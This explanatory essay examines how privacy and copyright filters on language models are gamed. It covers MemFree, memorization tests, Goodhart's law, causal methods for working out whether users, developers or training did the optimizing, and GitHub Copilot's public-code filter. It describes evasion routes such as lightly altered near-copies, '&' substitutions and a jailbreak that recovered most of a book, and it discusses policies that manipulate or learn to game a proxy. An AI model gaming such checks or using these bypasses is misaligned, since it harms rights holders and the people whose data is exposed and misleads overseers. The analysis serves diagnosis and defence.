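# Identifying the optimizer when privacy and copyright filters are gamed

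## What does it mean to game a privacy or copyright filter?

Companies train large language models to predict text, using very large collections of writing that include personal details and copyrighted works. The trained models can sometimes reproduce parts of that writing, so developers add checks. A filter may block output that matches a known text, or a test may count how often the model declines to recite a book. Each check is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure directly. Gaming a proxy means scoring well on it without meeting the goal. The word "gaming" suggests that someone is responsible, though in many cases it is hard to say who, or whether anyone is.

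*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) presents MemFree, a filter designed to stop verbatim copying that still lets some recognisable copies through. MemFree uses a list of ten-token runs (a token is a word or a piece of one) that occur at least ten times in the training data. As the model writes, the filter blocks any token that would complete a listed run, and the model uses its next choice instead. This keeps every listed run out of the output, and it made the output much less like the original overall. But some passages still looked like copies to a human reader, because the familiar text continued after a misspelling, a change of spacing, or an "&" in place of "and". Changing one token in every ten is enough to pass the filter, and a passage changed that lightly is easy to recognise. GitHub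 offered users a filter based on the same principle in Copilot, its code-writing assistant.

### How a model writes and how it learns

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one, the program appends it, and the calculation starts again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

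p(y₁ … yₙ | prompt) = p(y₁ | prompt) × p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

If a model gives each token in a fifty-token passage a probability of 0.99, it produces the exact passage about 60% of the time. At 0.9 per token, it does so about once in 200 tries. To reproduce a long passage exactly, a model therefore needs a probability close to 1 for almost every token. A model with slightly lower probabilities will tend to produce the passage with small errors.

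The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Gradient descent adjusts these weights. It computes a loss, which is higher when the model does worse, then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss and moves each weight a small step in that direction.

In supervised training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token in an existing text. Memorizing a passage is one way to lower that loss, so a model can learn to copy even if nobody intended it to. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model's own outputs and makes well-rewarded ones more probable, including those that earn the reward in ways the designers did not foresee. Unlike either kind of training, a filter like MemFree leaves the weights unchanged and acts after the model has computed its probabilities.

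### Stored text, and what the two goals ask for

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorized a specific piece of training text if its weights store that text in some form, and someone extracts the text by getting the model to output it. The usual test, described in *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), takes 100 tokens of known training text, prompts the model with the first 50 and counts a success if the model continues with the other 50 exactly.

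Fifty tokens is about 37 words, and the length matters because a model can sometimes guess a shorter ending it wasn't trained on. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran the test with ten-token endings on OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. The model completed Wikipedia passages from outside its training data roughly 24% as often as passages from inside it, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions reflected only predictable English. The test also cannot prove that a passage is absent from the model's weights, which may contain it even if no prompt tried so far has produced it.

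The goals of privacy and copyright filters are broader than any string comparison. The system should not expose people's data or reproduce protected expression, but the law has not settled where reproduction takes place. Ahmed and colleagues report that two United States judgments found that training can be fair use, with limitations, while a German court in *GEMA v. OpenAI* held that memorized text inside the model can be an infringing copy, as can the text it outputs. The German ruling was under appeal when they wrote in January 2026. If the German view prevails, even a perfect output filter cannot fully meet the copyright goal.

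### The common proxies

A verbatim filter checks whether output exactly repeats a known text over some minimum length. It misses near-copies, which a reader would call copied but which differ enough to pass. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured how much exact matching misses. They counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing it from its opening. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, 1.42% of passages qualified under exact matching and 2.57% when a few tokens were allowed to differ. For some passages, the probability rose from zero to more than 0.85.

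Their example from *The Great Gatsby* shows how this happens. Llama 1 13B, an early open model from Meta, continues one passage word for word about once in seven tries. If two slightly different continuations also count, the chance of a recognisable copy rises to at least 36%. Greedy decoding produces one of these variants, so the usual extraction test would record a failed extraction.

A looser filter would catch more memorized text, but it also needs a threshold. Ippolito and colleagues counted output as memorized if its BLEU score, a measure of overlapping word sequences, exceeded 0.75. On unfiltered output, this test found up to twice as many cases as exact matching. They chose the threshold by looking at examples, and they warn that it may overcount or undercount memorization.

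Refusal rates measure how often a model declines requests for protected or private text, not whether the text is still in the weights. A model can have a high refusal rate whether much or little of that text can be extracted from it. In tests that Ahmed and colleagues ran in August and September 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined a direct instruction to continue the first Harry Potter book, but it produced 95.8% of the book nearly word for word after a jailbreak, a prompt altered to get around the safeguards. This result was extreme, and most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered a tenth of the text or less.

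Membership inference is an attack that guesses whether a given record was in the training data, typically from the probability the model assigns to it. Researchers also use it as a privacy test, reasoning that a model that leaks little about membership probably leaks little else. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

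One step in that reasoning is weak, because a low membership inference score does not show that extraction will also fail. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models of up to a billion parameters to run one of the strongest known attacks. Under typical training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and they found no correlation between success at membership inference and success at extraction.

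Scores can also overstate how much a model has memorized. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, point to "blind" methods that never query the model yet beat published attacks on the same benchmarks. These methods can only be detecting differences between the two sets of texts, such as their dates. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, matched the two sets for wording and, where they could, for quality and date. The best of 18 attacks then averaged an AUC of 0.68. When they let the sets differ, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42, although what the model had memorized stayed the same.

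Personal-data detectors look for explicit identifiers such as names and telephone numbers, and developers use them to clean text before training or release. These detectors can miss identifying details in the surrounding text. A note saying that "the only midwife on the island" was treated for hepatitis last spring contains no explicit identifier, but every islander would know who she is. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested cleaned text by trying to re-identify people from what was left, and found that Microsoft's Azure removal tool failed to protect 74% of the information in MedQA, a medical dataset. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that removing words does not guarantee protection against an attacker who reasons from context.

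Unlearning is further training meant to remove the influence of chosen data from a model. Its benchmarks consist of questions about the removed material, with answers commonly scored by word overlap with the original or by the probability of the forgotten text. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), these scores mainly measure output behaviour, and a method that scores well may still leak the material in paraphrase. Indirect questions can also reveal what a model retains. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of a model that can no longer state Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent his country is on. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) criticizes standard benchmarks, including WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, for using only direct, isolated questions.

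### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a different sort of thing from these proxies, because it limits the training procedure and does not inspect outputs. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, removing any single record from the training data would change the finished model only slightly. Developers usually ensure this by capping how much each record can change the weights at each step of gradient descent and then adding random noise. Rewording cannot get around this limit because the limit does not depend on wording.

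The guarantee of differential privacy depends on what counts as a record. If a telephone number appears in fifty documents and each document is one record, the factor e^ε grows to e^(50ε) for all fifty. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the factor is about 1.1 for one document and about 148 for fifty. A widely quoted passage from a novel has the same problem.

Differential privacy can also reduce the quality of models and text. In 2022 Ippolito and colleagues called differentially private training the gold standard, but said that it produced worse generative models and that no state-of-the-art large language model used it. Xin and colleagues found that using differential privacy to clean text reduced the risk of re-identification but made the text considerably less useful.

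### Specification gaming and Goodhart's law

In AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, specification gaming is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*). In one case from this post by the AI company DeepMind, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Through reinforcement learning, the arm learned to flip the red block upside down instead. The post compares this to a student who copies someone else's homework and gets the marks without learning the material.

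The definition covers behaviour regardless of its cause. The student chose to copy, while the robot arm flips the block because earlier flips earned reward and training made them more frequent. MemFree's near-copies also fit the definition, since they obey the rule against exact runs but defeat its purpose. However, the models had finished training before anyone attached the filter.

Learned specification gaming is specification gaming that a system learns in training because a flawed objective rewards it. Metric overfitting happens when people repeatedly choose among systems by one metric until the score no longer reflects the goal. Krakovna and colleagues expect correct specification to matter more as learning algorithms improve, because a better algorithm can find a loophole that a weaker one would miss. That argument applies to a privacy filter only if some process is optimizing against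 the filter.

Goodhart's law is an older and more general idea. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its link to the goal. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

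| Variant | How the link breaks | A privacy or copyright example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the top score also chooses lucky noise | A team tests twenty models for leaks and ships the one with the lowest score, which is partly a fortunate sample |
| Extremal | Selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship does not hold | Once exact matches reach zero, all the copying that remains is near-copying, and the count no longer tracks it |
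| Causal | An intervention changes the proxy without acting on the goal | A developer adds a step that swaps one word in every ten, and the match count falls while readers still get the book |
| Adversarial | Another agent, with other aims, acts on the proxy | A user who knows the filter's rule asks for the chapter with every "and" written as "&" |

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants of Goodhart's law often occur together. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the effect weak when further optimization is useless for the goal and strong when it does harm. Tightening a filter after it has stopped helping is a weak case. It becomes a strong one if the filter lets near-copies through and a publisher therefore believes the text is original.

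The meaning of "adversarial" varies between papers. In the table, the adversary is a person outside the system. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), it is the trained model's own policy (the behaviour its weights produce), which actively manipulates the proxy. The paper expresses doubt that the models it studied could do this, but suggests that later ones might.

### Developers, users, training, or nothing

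We can know which variant of Goodhart's law applies without knowing which process optimized the proxy. A leak score, for example, can become a worse measure of real leakage because engineers kept the best-scoring of twenty models, or because gradient descent took a million small steps to improve the score. Both processes are optimizers, meaning they search among options and keep those that score better on some measure. They differ in their feedback path, which is how the proxy's result reaches the process and changes what it does next.

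Developers use the filter's feedback by hand. They run the test, read the result, change the data or the filter settings, and run the test again. Users see whether an answer was blocked or allowed, try other prompts, and keep the ones that get them the text. Training gets feedback from the filter only if the filter's verdict enters the loss or the reward, and that feedback then changes the model's weights.

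A fourth possibility is that nothing searched for the gap. A rule against exact copies allows near-copies from the start, and a model that has memorized a passage gives high probability to many slight variants of it. MemFree seems to be such a case. The filter selects, token by token, for whatever avoids a listed run of tokens, but it does not favour near-copies over new writing, and its rejections do not affect the next response to the same prompt. Ippolito and colleagues write that models were "cheating" the filter, but they put the word in quotation marks, and it is best read as a description of the output. Whether a given process did the optimizing is a causal question about what would have changed if the proxy's verdict had been different.

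Identifying the optimizer matters because the remedy depends on it. If developers have overfitted a metric, they need tests they have not tuned against, preferably ones held by someone else. If users search for bypasses, the company can monitor repeated attempts and widen the filter to cover the transformations people actually use. If the model has learned in training to satisfy a flawed reward, developers have to change the reward and probably the weights too, because the weights already carry the behaviour. If nothing searched for a way around the filter, the proxy was too narrow from the start, and developers need to measure near-copies or keep the text out of the model.

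A wrong diagnosis can make the problem worse. Suppose a team mistook MemFree's near-copies for learned evasion and responded by training the model with a penalty for every ten-token match. The filter's results would then influence the weights for the first time, and gradient descent would favour near-copies wherever they scored better than new writing.

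## How can one tell which process did the optimizing?

A process has optimized against a filter only if it would have acted differently had the filter worked differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of counterfactual to define agency, and proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge something else if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may block a pipe as well as a valve would, but it is not an agent, because it would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

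A near-copy may pass a verbatim filter by accident, or because somebody adjusted it until it passed. One often cannot tell which from the text alone, so one has to change the filter and look for a response.

### Variables and the mechanisms behind them

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the idea with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. Cheese lies in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse chooses a direction, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. Choosing right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30.

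Three ordinary variables take a value in each round: the direction the mouse chooses, the square it reaches and whether it finds the cheese. Each variable has a mechanism, which is the rule that sets its value given its causes. The three mechanisms are how the mouse chooses a direction, how slippery the ice is and how likely the cheese is to be in each square.

An experimenter can change either a variable or a mechanism. Pushing the mouse left in one round changes a variable, and shows what happens to a mouse on the left. Putting the cheese on the left in nine rounds out of ten changes a mechanism. If the mouse then begins to head left, its way of choosing must depend on where the cheese tends to be. This response of one mechanism to another is the sign of an agent. Most physical mechanisms don't respond this way, so the ice stays just as slippery when someone moves the cheese.

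The mouse needs enough rounds to find out about the change. If a process has no way of learning about a change, its behavior cannot show whether it would have adapted.

With a filter, the ordinary variables include the user's prompt, the model's raw output, the filter's decision and the text the reader sees. The mechanisms include the user's prompting habits, the model's policy and the filter's rule. Overriding one decision by hand changes a variable, while changing the minimum match length for a month changes a mechanism and gives users, developers and training runs time to adapt.

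### The discovery algorithm and what it assumes

The algorithm that Kenton and colleagues propose starts by looking for causes one pair at a time. It holds everything else fixed, varies W and checks whether V changes. In symbols, where do(·) marks an intervention and Y stands for all the other variables and mechanisms, it draws an arrow from W to V if, for some setting y and two values w and w′,

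P(V | do(Y = y, W = w)) ≠ P(V | do(Y = y, W = w′))

Holding the rest fixed matters because effects can be indirect. If a stricter filter leads users to write different prompts, the model's answers will change, even though it would have answered the old prompts as before. In that case, there is an arrow from the filter's rule to the users' habits but none to the model's policy.

The algorithm then checks why a mechanism responds. It cuts the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, so that the mouse is equally likely to be fed wherever it stands. A mouse that adjusted to the ice only to reach the cheese will stop adjusting. The algorithm also cuts the link between the mouse's choice and its position. If the mouse still changed its choices when the cheese moved, it could not be doing so for the sake of the consequences, and the algorithm would not count that response as evidence of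 a decision.

The same check separates two kinds of pressure on a filter. Suppose the filter keeps issuing verdicts but no longer blocks anything. Users who only wanted the text stop caring about the match length, because the verdict was only an obstacle to them. A training run with the verdict in its loss keeps responding to it, because the loss counts a match whether or not anyone is refused the text. Developers could respond either way, depending on whether their managers judge them by the block rate or by what leaks.

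Kenton and colleagues prove that the method recovers the right agents and goals under five assumptions. Agents must make the best available choice in every situation and break ties the same way each time. The experimenter must be able to give each variable any relationship to its causes. Only decisions may respond to other mechanisms in the goal-directed way just described. Each agent's decisions and goals must form a separate cluster.

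People who deal with filters often violate the first assumption. A user may ignore a drop in match length from 150 characters to 140, yet react strongly at 75, so a response is better evidence than the lack of one. The assumption about separate clusters also causes problems. When Kenton and colleagues applied the algorithm to a human and a robot who share a goal, it merged them into a single agent. A team that picks models by their leak score and a training run that minimises the same score also share a goal, so the algorithm could merge them into one optimizer.

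### Cutting the match length from 150 characters to 75

A hypothetical filter checks each finished response against an index of known texts and withholds the response if any run of 150 or more characters matches. The company then cuts the limit to 75 characters, about a dozen English words.

In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 raw responses contain a match of at least 150 characters, and another 30 have a longest match of 75 to 149. The old 150-character rule blocks 20 responses, and the new 75-character rule blocks 50. A frozen model, whose weights no longer change, would produce the same responses under either rule. The increase in blocked output therefore comes entirely from the rule change, not from the model adapting.

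For the same reason, testers should compare raw output generated with the filter switched off. Filtered text will look different after the change even if nothing has adapted. The problem is worse with filters such as MemFree, which intervene while the model is writing. The model may return to the memorized passage after each interruption, leaving many matches just short of the limit. That pattern looks like careful evasion, but a frozen model and a fixed rule can produce it.

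The four possibilities lead to different predictions. The most useful measurement is the raw output on a set of prompts written before the change and never revised.

| Process | Raw output on the fixed prompts | What else changes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with the filter outside it | Same as before, apart from random sampling | The filter blocks more responses | At once, with no further change |
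| Users searching for bypasses | Same as before | People ask for shorter pieces or altered wording, and the block rate falls back from its peak | Within hours or weeks of meeting the new rule |
| Developers tuning to the metric | Same until the next release, then possibly different | The team changes the data, the instructions to the model, the filter settings or the choice of model | In a step, at the release |
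| Model retrained with the verdict in its loss | Fewer matches of 75 characters or more, even with the filter off, and perhaps more near-copies | Prompts need not change at all | During the training run, and lasting after it |

A new release can contain both hand tuning and retraining, so the release date can't separate their effects. To test whether retraining used the filter's verdict, a developer could train two copies of the model from the same starting weights on the same data, using the 150-character verdict in one copy's loss and the 75-character verdict in the other's. Any retraining changes a model somewhat, but comparing the copies removes the changes they share. If they differ mainly in how often they produce matches of 75 to 149 characters, the verdict has shaped the weights.

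However, a model could also adapt to the stricter penalty without gaming it, by copying less of everything, as the company hoped. To find out whether it did, testers have to count near-copies as well as exact matches. If both fall, the proxy has worked as intended. If exact matches fall while near-copies hold steady or rise, training has improved the score without much progress towards the goal.

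### Three questions for a real system

Few people will ever run the full algorithm on a commercial product. Three simpler questions recover much of what it would find.

Engineers can often tell from a system's design whether a feedback path exists from the filter to a given process. Without one, the process could not have optimized against the filter. This rules out a training run if the filter's verdicts never reached it, directly or through the choice of data. But a feedback path does not prove influence, since developers may receive a weekly leak score and never open the file.

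Timing also helps identify the optimizer. Users can respond to a filter within minutes, developers usually respond between releases, and training can change the model's behavior only while somebody is updating the weights. If the block rate drops three days after a rule change, with no new model or settings, that suggests users adapted. Timing is weaker evidence when a company updates its models every week, because the timescales overlap.

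The most informative test is to keep the filter's verdicts from one process at a time and see whether the leaks that the filter misses disappear. For training, a developer can train a twin of the model without the verdict in the loss. For developers, an outside group can score the release on a test that the team has never seen. Users are harder to cut off because they learn the verdict by seeing whether the text arrives. Testers can instead compare each person's first prompt with the prompts that followed a refusal, though this is imperfect because some users arrive with a bypass they have read about elsewhere.

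To test a trained model, one has to cut the path from the filter's verdict to the model before training, because cutting it afterwards leaves the weights and the learned behaviour unchanged. If the gap is just as large with every path cut, no process produced it by searching.

### When two causes act together

Real products can have several feedback paths active at once. In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model against a leak detector while users search for bypasses. Testers measure undetected leaks per 1,000 prompts with both processes, with each alone, and with neither.

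| | No training on the proxy | Training on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| No user search | 2 | 6 |
| User search | 10 | 40 |

User search alone adds 8 leaks to the baseline of 2, and training alone adds 4. If the two effects added up, the rate with both would be 2 + 8 + 4 = 14. It is 40, so the remaining 26 leaks are an interaction, which appears only when both causes are present. For example, training might make the model more inclined to produce near-copies that the detector misses, while users discover the prompts that elicit them.

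One way to estimate the users' share of the problem is to remove user search from the combined case, which lowers the rate from 40 to 6, a fall of 34. Removing training instead lowers it from 40 to 10, a fall of 30. The two falls add up to 64, but the whole increase over the baseline is only 38, because the interaction between user search and training disappears when either is removed and so is counted twice.

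A company could agree to split the 26 evenly, which would assign 21 leaks to users and 17 to training. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each participant's contribution over every order in which they could join, gives this same split. It may be a fair convention, but the measurements would fit any other division of the 26 equally well, so neither cause has a unique share of the leaks.

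Even the size of the interaction depends on whether one expects the effects to add or to multiply. User search alone multiplies the baseline by 5, and training alone by 3. If the effects multiplied, the combined rate would be 30, and the observed 40 would exceed it by only a third. Anyone who reports an interaction should therefore say which they expected.

Choosing a remedy is easier, because the choice depends on what each intervention would achieve. Stopping user search would leave 6 leaks per 1,000 prompts and dropping the proxy from training would leave 10, so stopping user search is better if the company can do only one. But the company may still prefer to drop the proxy, since it has far more control over its own loss function than over its users.

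Rates this low also require large tests. With 1,000 independent prompts in each of the four conditions, the 95% margin of error on training's separate effect of 4 would be about 5.5, so the testers could not distinguish the effect from zero. With 10,000 prompts per condition, the margin falls to about 1.7.

It may make more sense to treat two closely coupled processes as one optimizer. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) argue in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that a group counts as a single agent when a simpler model, with one agent in place of the group, correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes. They simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels, then altered the citizens' preferences. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, treating each country as one agent cut the prediction error by 89% when the median vote decided, but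 increased the error by 9% when a randomly chosen citizen decided.

If a company trains on highly rated conversations, and users give high ratings to answers that got past the filter, the users' search for such answers would affect the weights. A model of users and training together might then predict the response to a new filter rule better than a model of either alone.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that if no part of a group ever changes its mechanism in response to another, the group as a whole cannot be a responding agent either. The proof requires the simplified model to match the detailed model exactly and to keep apart any inputs that differ in the detailed one. A frozen model and a fixed filter are both parts that do not respond, so where those conditions hold, combining them can produce near-copies but not an optimizer.

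### Whether the model or its training adapts

A critic could reply that the test misses optimization that happened during training. Two frozen models might both produce near-copies, one because training penalised exact matches and the other by chance. If the filter changed today, neither model would adapt. But training did optimize the first model against the filter, and the results are still in its weights.

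Kenton and colleagues accept the point about frozen systems and illustrate it with a thermostat. If someone swaps the heater for a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on whenever the room gets cold. If the designers had known about the swap, they would have built a different thermostat. So Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only together with its design process. Likewise, they count a reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces.

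This answers the critic only if testers apply the test to the right object. Changing the match length on a deployed model shows whether the model is adapting now. If it doesn't respond, testers learn little about how its behaviour arose. To find out whether the behaviour came from past optimization, they have to rerun training under another rule, which may be very expensive for a large model.

Leaving a variable out of the analysis can also change which process is identified as the optimizer. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, the variables are a thermometer, its blueprint and the accuracy of its readings, and their algorithm labels the blueprint as the decision. If they leave out the blueprint, the algorithm labels the thermometer as the decision instead, because a change in the temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. They consider both answers reasonable, each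 relative to its set of variables.

An auditor of language models can easily end up in the second position. If she records only the filter's rule and the output of each release, she will find that releases made under a stricter rule produce fewer long matches, and the model will seem to adapt to the filter. Once she adds the engineers' choices and the training loss to her records, she may find that one of those responds to the rule instead. How well the evidence supports a claim that a model "learned to evade" a filter therefore depends on which other processes the investigator checked.

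### Adaptation within a conversation

A model's behaviour can change during a conversation even when its weights are frozen, because the text in front of it affects what it writes next. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on small mazes written out as text. The model collected the key in all 100 runs when a locked door stood in the way, and in 17% of runs when the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless.

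The behaviour changed when its consequences changed, as the definition of an agent requires, although nobody changed the weights. It is less clear whether the policy changed, because one can also describe the model as following one fixed rule, which takes it to the key when the text shows a door and usually doesn't otherwise. Under that description, the door is just a variable the model observes, and no mechanism has responded to another.

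MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, criticise *Discovering Agents* on this point. They write that it never defines what makes something a mechanism, and that the same causal model can be drawn with or without mechanism variables. In their version of the mouse example, the algorithm finds an agent in one drawing and none in the other. This is a serious weakness in a definition of an agent, but it matters less for the threshold test, where the investigator can name the rule that changed and the behaviour that might respond.

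A filter gives a model feedback only if its verdict enters the text that the model reads. A model that answers one prompt and never receives the result has no feedback path. If a coding assistant receives the message "blocked: matches public code" and automatically tries again, it has a feedback path within the session, as does any model that can see its own score during a conversation. Testers can cut this path by replacing the message with a neutral error.

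The maze results also show that behaviour can easily suggest a goal that the task does not contain. In the mazes with no door, 75% of the model's wrong moves went towards the useless key. When two routes were equally short and one held a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. An observer who saw only those runs might conclude that the task was to collect keys. Arghal and colleagues argue that researchers should examine a model's internal representations as well as its actions.

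### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

*Discovering Agents* gives a yes-or-no answer, while later work has tried to measure how goal-directed a system is. MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. They build model policies that range from random to perfect at achieving the goal and are otherwise as unpredictable as possible. They then use the policy that best predicts the system's behaviour, and the score is its average gain in log predicted probability over random behaviour.

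A mouse that always heads towards the cheese when it has two options scores ln 2, or about 0.69. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19. A system that cannot affect the goal scores 0.

In one of their experiments, they trained optimal policies for a small grid world and made the task easier by enlarging the target. The score for pursuing the target fell from 37.8 with one target square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. The policies were optimal throughout, but success is weaker evidence that a system was aiming for the target when many policies would succeed. Likewise, almost any newly written paragraph passes a verbatim filter, so passing is very little evidence that a model was trying to pass. Far fewer outputs would pass while still delivering a recognisable chapter, so a high rate of them would be stronger evidence that the model was aiming for that result.

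The measure depends on choosing that target well. MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would not be very informative, because any deterministic policy looks perfectly directed at its own actions. An investigator would need to score it against some consequence of the text, such as the filter's verdict combined with a reader's judgement that the passage is a copy. The score also reflects behaviour only in the conditions tested. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions of the kind Kenton and colleagues use might separate real goals from ones that merely fit the data, but leave this to future work.

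A low rate of evasion can also mean that a model lacks the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate skill from effort by testing the parts of a task on their own and estimating how well the model would do if it used those abilities fully. Their measure is

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score at full use of its abilities − random score)

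so that 1 means full use and 0 means no better than chance. They applied it to models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using tasks with toy blocks. Most models estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, and much worse when it was one step in building a tower. Most of them scored below 1 on at least some tasks.

The same design would suit a model that reads a filter's verdicts and may try again. Testers could first ask it openly to reword passages until the filter accepts them, using text that nobody needs to protect, and then see how much of that ability it uses in ordinary work. If it cannot reword well enough even when asked, its failure to evade the filter is not evidence about its goals. Testers cannot use this measure to identify who trained the model to behave that way, so it only supplements the threshold test.

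### Working from outside

All of this assumes that someone can intervene. Kenton and colleagues assume access to experimental data and leave open when observation alone would be enough to discover agents. Computing the score from MacDermott and colleagues also requires running different policies in the environment. People outside a company can rarely change its filter, retrain its model or read its users' prompts.

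Outsiders can do more when a model's weights are public. They can run the model without a filter, then attach filters with two different match lengths and check that the raw output stays the same. If the developer has also published earlier checkpoints and the training code, they can look for the point at which near-copies became more common and, with smaller models, repeat the training without the suspected penalty.

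With a hosted product, the best available substitute is to send the same set of prompts every day. Because the prompts stay the same, a sustained change in the answers must come from the company's side. An announced filter change then serves as a natural experiment, which is more informative if the change reaches some customers before others, because those still under the old filter provide a comparison. Version histories help to date new models, but companies sometimes change a filter, a model and its instructions together, which leaves an outsider with three possible causes for a single change in the answers.

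Logs of real prompts would show whether users adapt, provided the logs track the same users over time. After a filter becomes stricter, some users whose prompts keep being refused will give up and leave. The average prompt then changes and the block rate falls, even though nobody has learned a bypass. Only a record of each user's successive prompts can distinguish those who looked for a bypass from those who left.

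## Who got past Copilot's filter: the model, the user or the company?

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types, and users can set it to withhold suggestions that match public code. Lightly altered copies still get through, and people disagree about who or what is responsible. Ippolito and colleagues tested the setting in 2022 and wrote that Copilot can "cheat". A group of programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI, which developed the underlying model. They alleged that GitHub had tuned Copilot to make small changes. According to the programmers' *Appellants’ Reply Brief* (2025), the companies accused them of manufacturing their injuries by prompting Copilot for their own code.

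### How often Copilot copied, and the filter GitHub added

Before Copilot's release, nearly 300 employees of GitHub and Microsoft used it in their daily work. In a study published in 2021, GitHub searched 453,780 Python suggestions from this trial for text that also appeared in the training data. The search counted every bracket and punctuation mark as a "word" and ignored spaces, tabs and line breaks. It flagged any overlap of at least 60 words, which is about six lines of typical code.

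The search flagged 473 suggestions. The study's author excluded by hand repeats, standard lists such as the prime numbers, and common ways of doing routine tasks. That left 41 recitations, or about one in every 11,000 suggestions Copilot made. An employee who used Copilot for Python would have seen one about every ten weeks (95% confidence interval 7 to 13 weeks). All 41 matched code in at least ten public files, and 35 matched code in more than a hundred. They usually appeared at the start of a file, where Copilot had little context. The author also warned that the search would miss some copies with an obvious source, so GitHub had acknowledged this kind of gap a year before it offered users a filter.

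GitHub later changed Copilot to make no suggestions until a file has some minimum content, which would have prevented some of the 41 recitations. One of the recited texts was the GNU General Public License, a widely used open-source licence, which Copilot had suggested as the opening of an empty file. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2023), the programmers cite the change as evidence that GitHub designed Copilot to hide licence terms from its users. The change can be interpreted as reducing copying or as removing clues to where code came from.

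In July 2022 GitHub introduced a setting called "Suggestions matching public code". If a user chooses "block", Copilot compares each suggestion and the code around it with public code on GitHub, using stretches of about 150 characters, and hides any suggestion that matches. GitHub's documentation, quoted in the *Second Amended Complaint* (2024), says that Copilot also hides "a near match", but it is unclear how near a match has to be. GitHub had not published the mechanism when Ippolito and colleagues ran their tests, and the documentation may describe a later version than the one they tested.

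If the user chooses "allow", the filter does not block matching code, so a copy that reaches the screen has not evaded it. GitHub has said that about 1% of suggestions may contain a match longer than about 150 characters. That rate is about a hundred times the recitation rate in the 2021 study, but GitHub's figure appears to include the commonplace code that the study's author manually excluded.

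### Near-copies from unaltered prompts

With the filter set to "block", Ippolito and colleagues prompted Copilot with unaltered passages that occur many times in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. In several cases Copilot continued them almost word for word. It misspelled a word and changed some capitals in the notice that accompanies the GNU licence, made small errors in a block of code that loads parts of Amazon's software kit, and changed the spacing in a table of network constants. The spacing result surprised them because, according to GitHub's documentation, the filter ignored whitespace. They suspected Copilot had replaced tabs with spaces.

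Altered prompts could also defeat the filter, but the unaltered ones are more useful for deciding who was responsible, because nobody had adjusted them to get a blocked passage through. A user who chooses a famous passage makes copying more likely but is not searching for a way around the filter.

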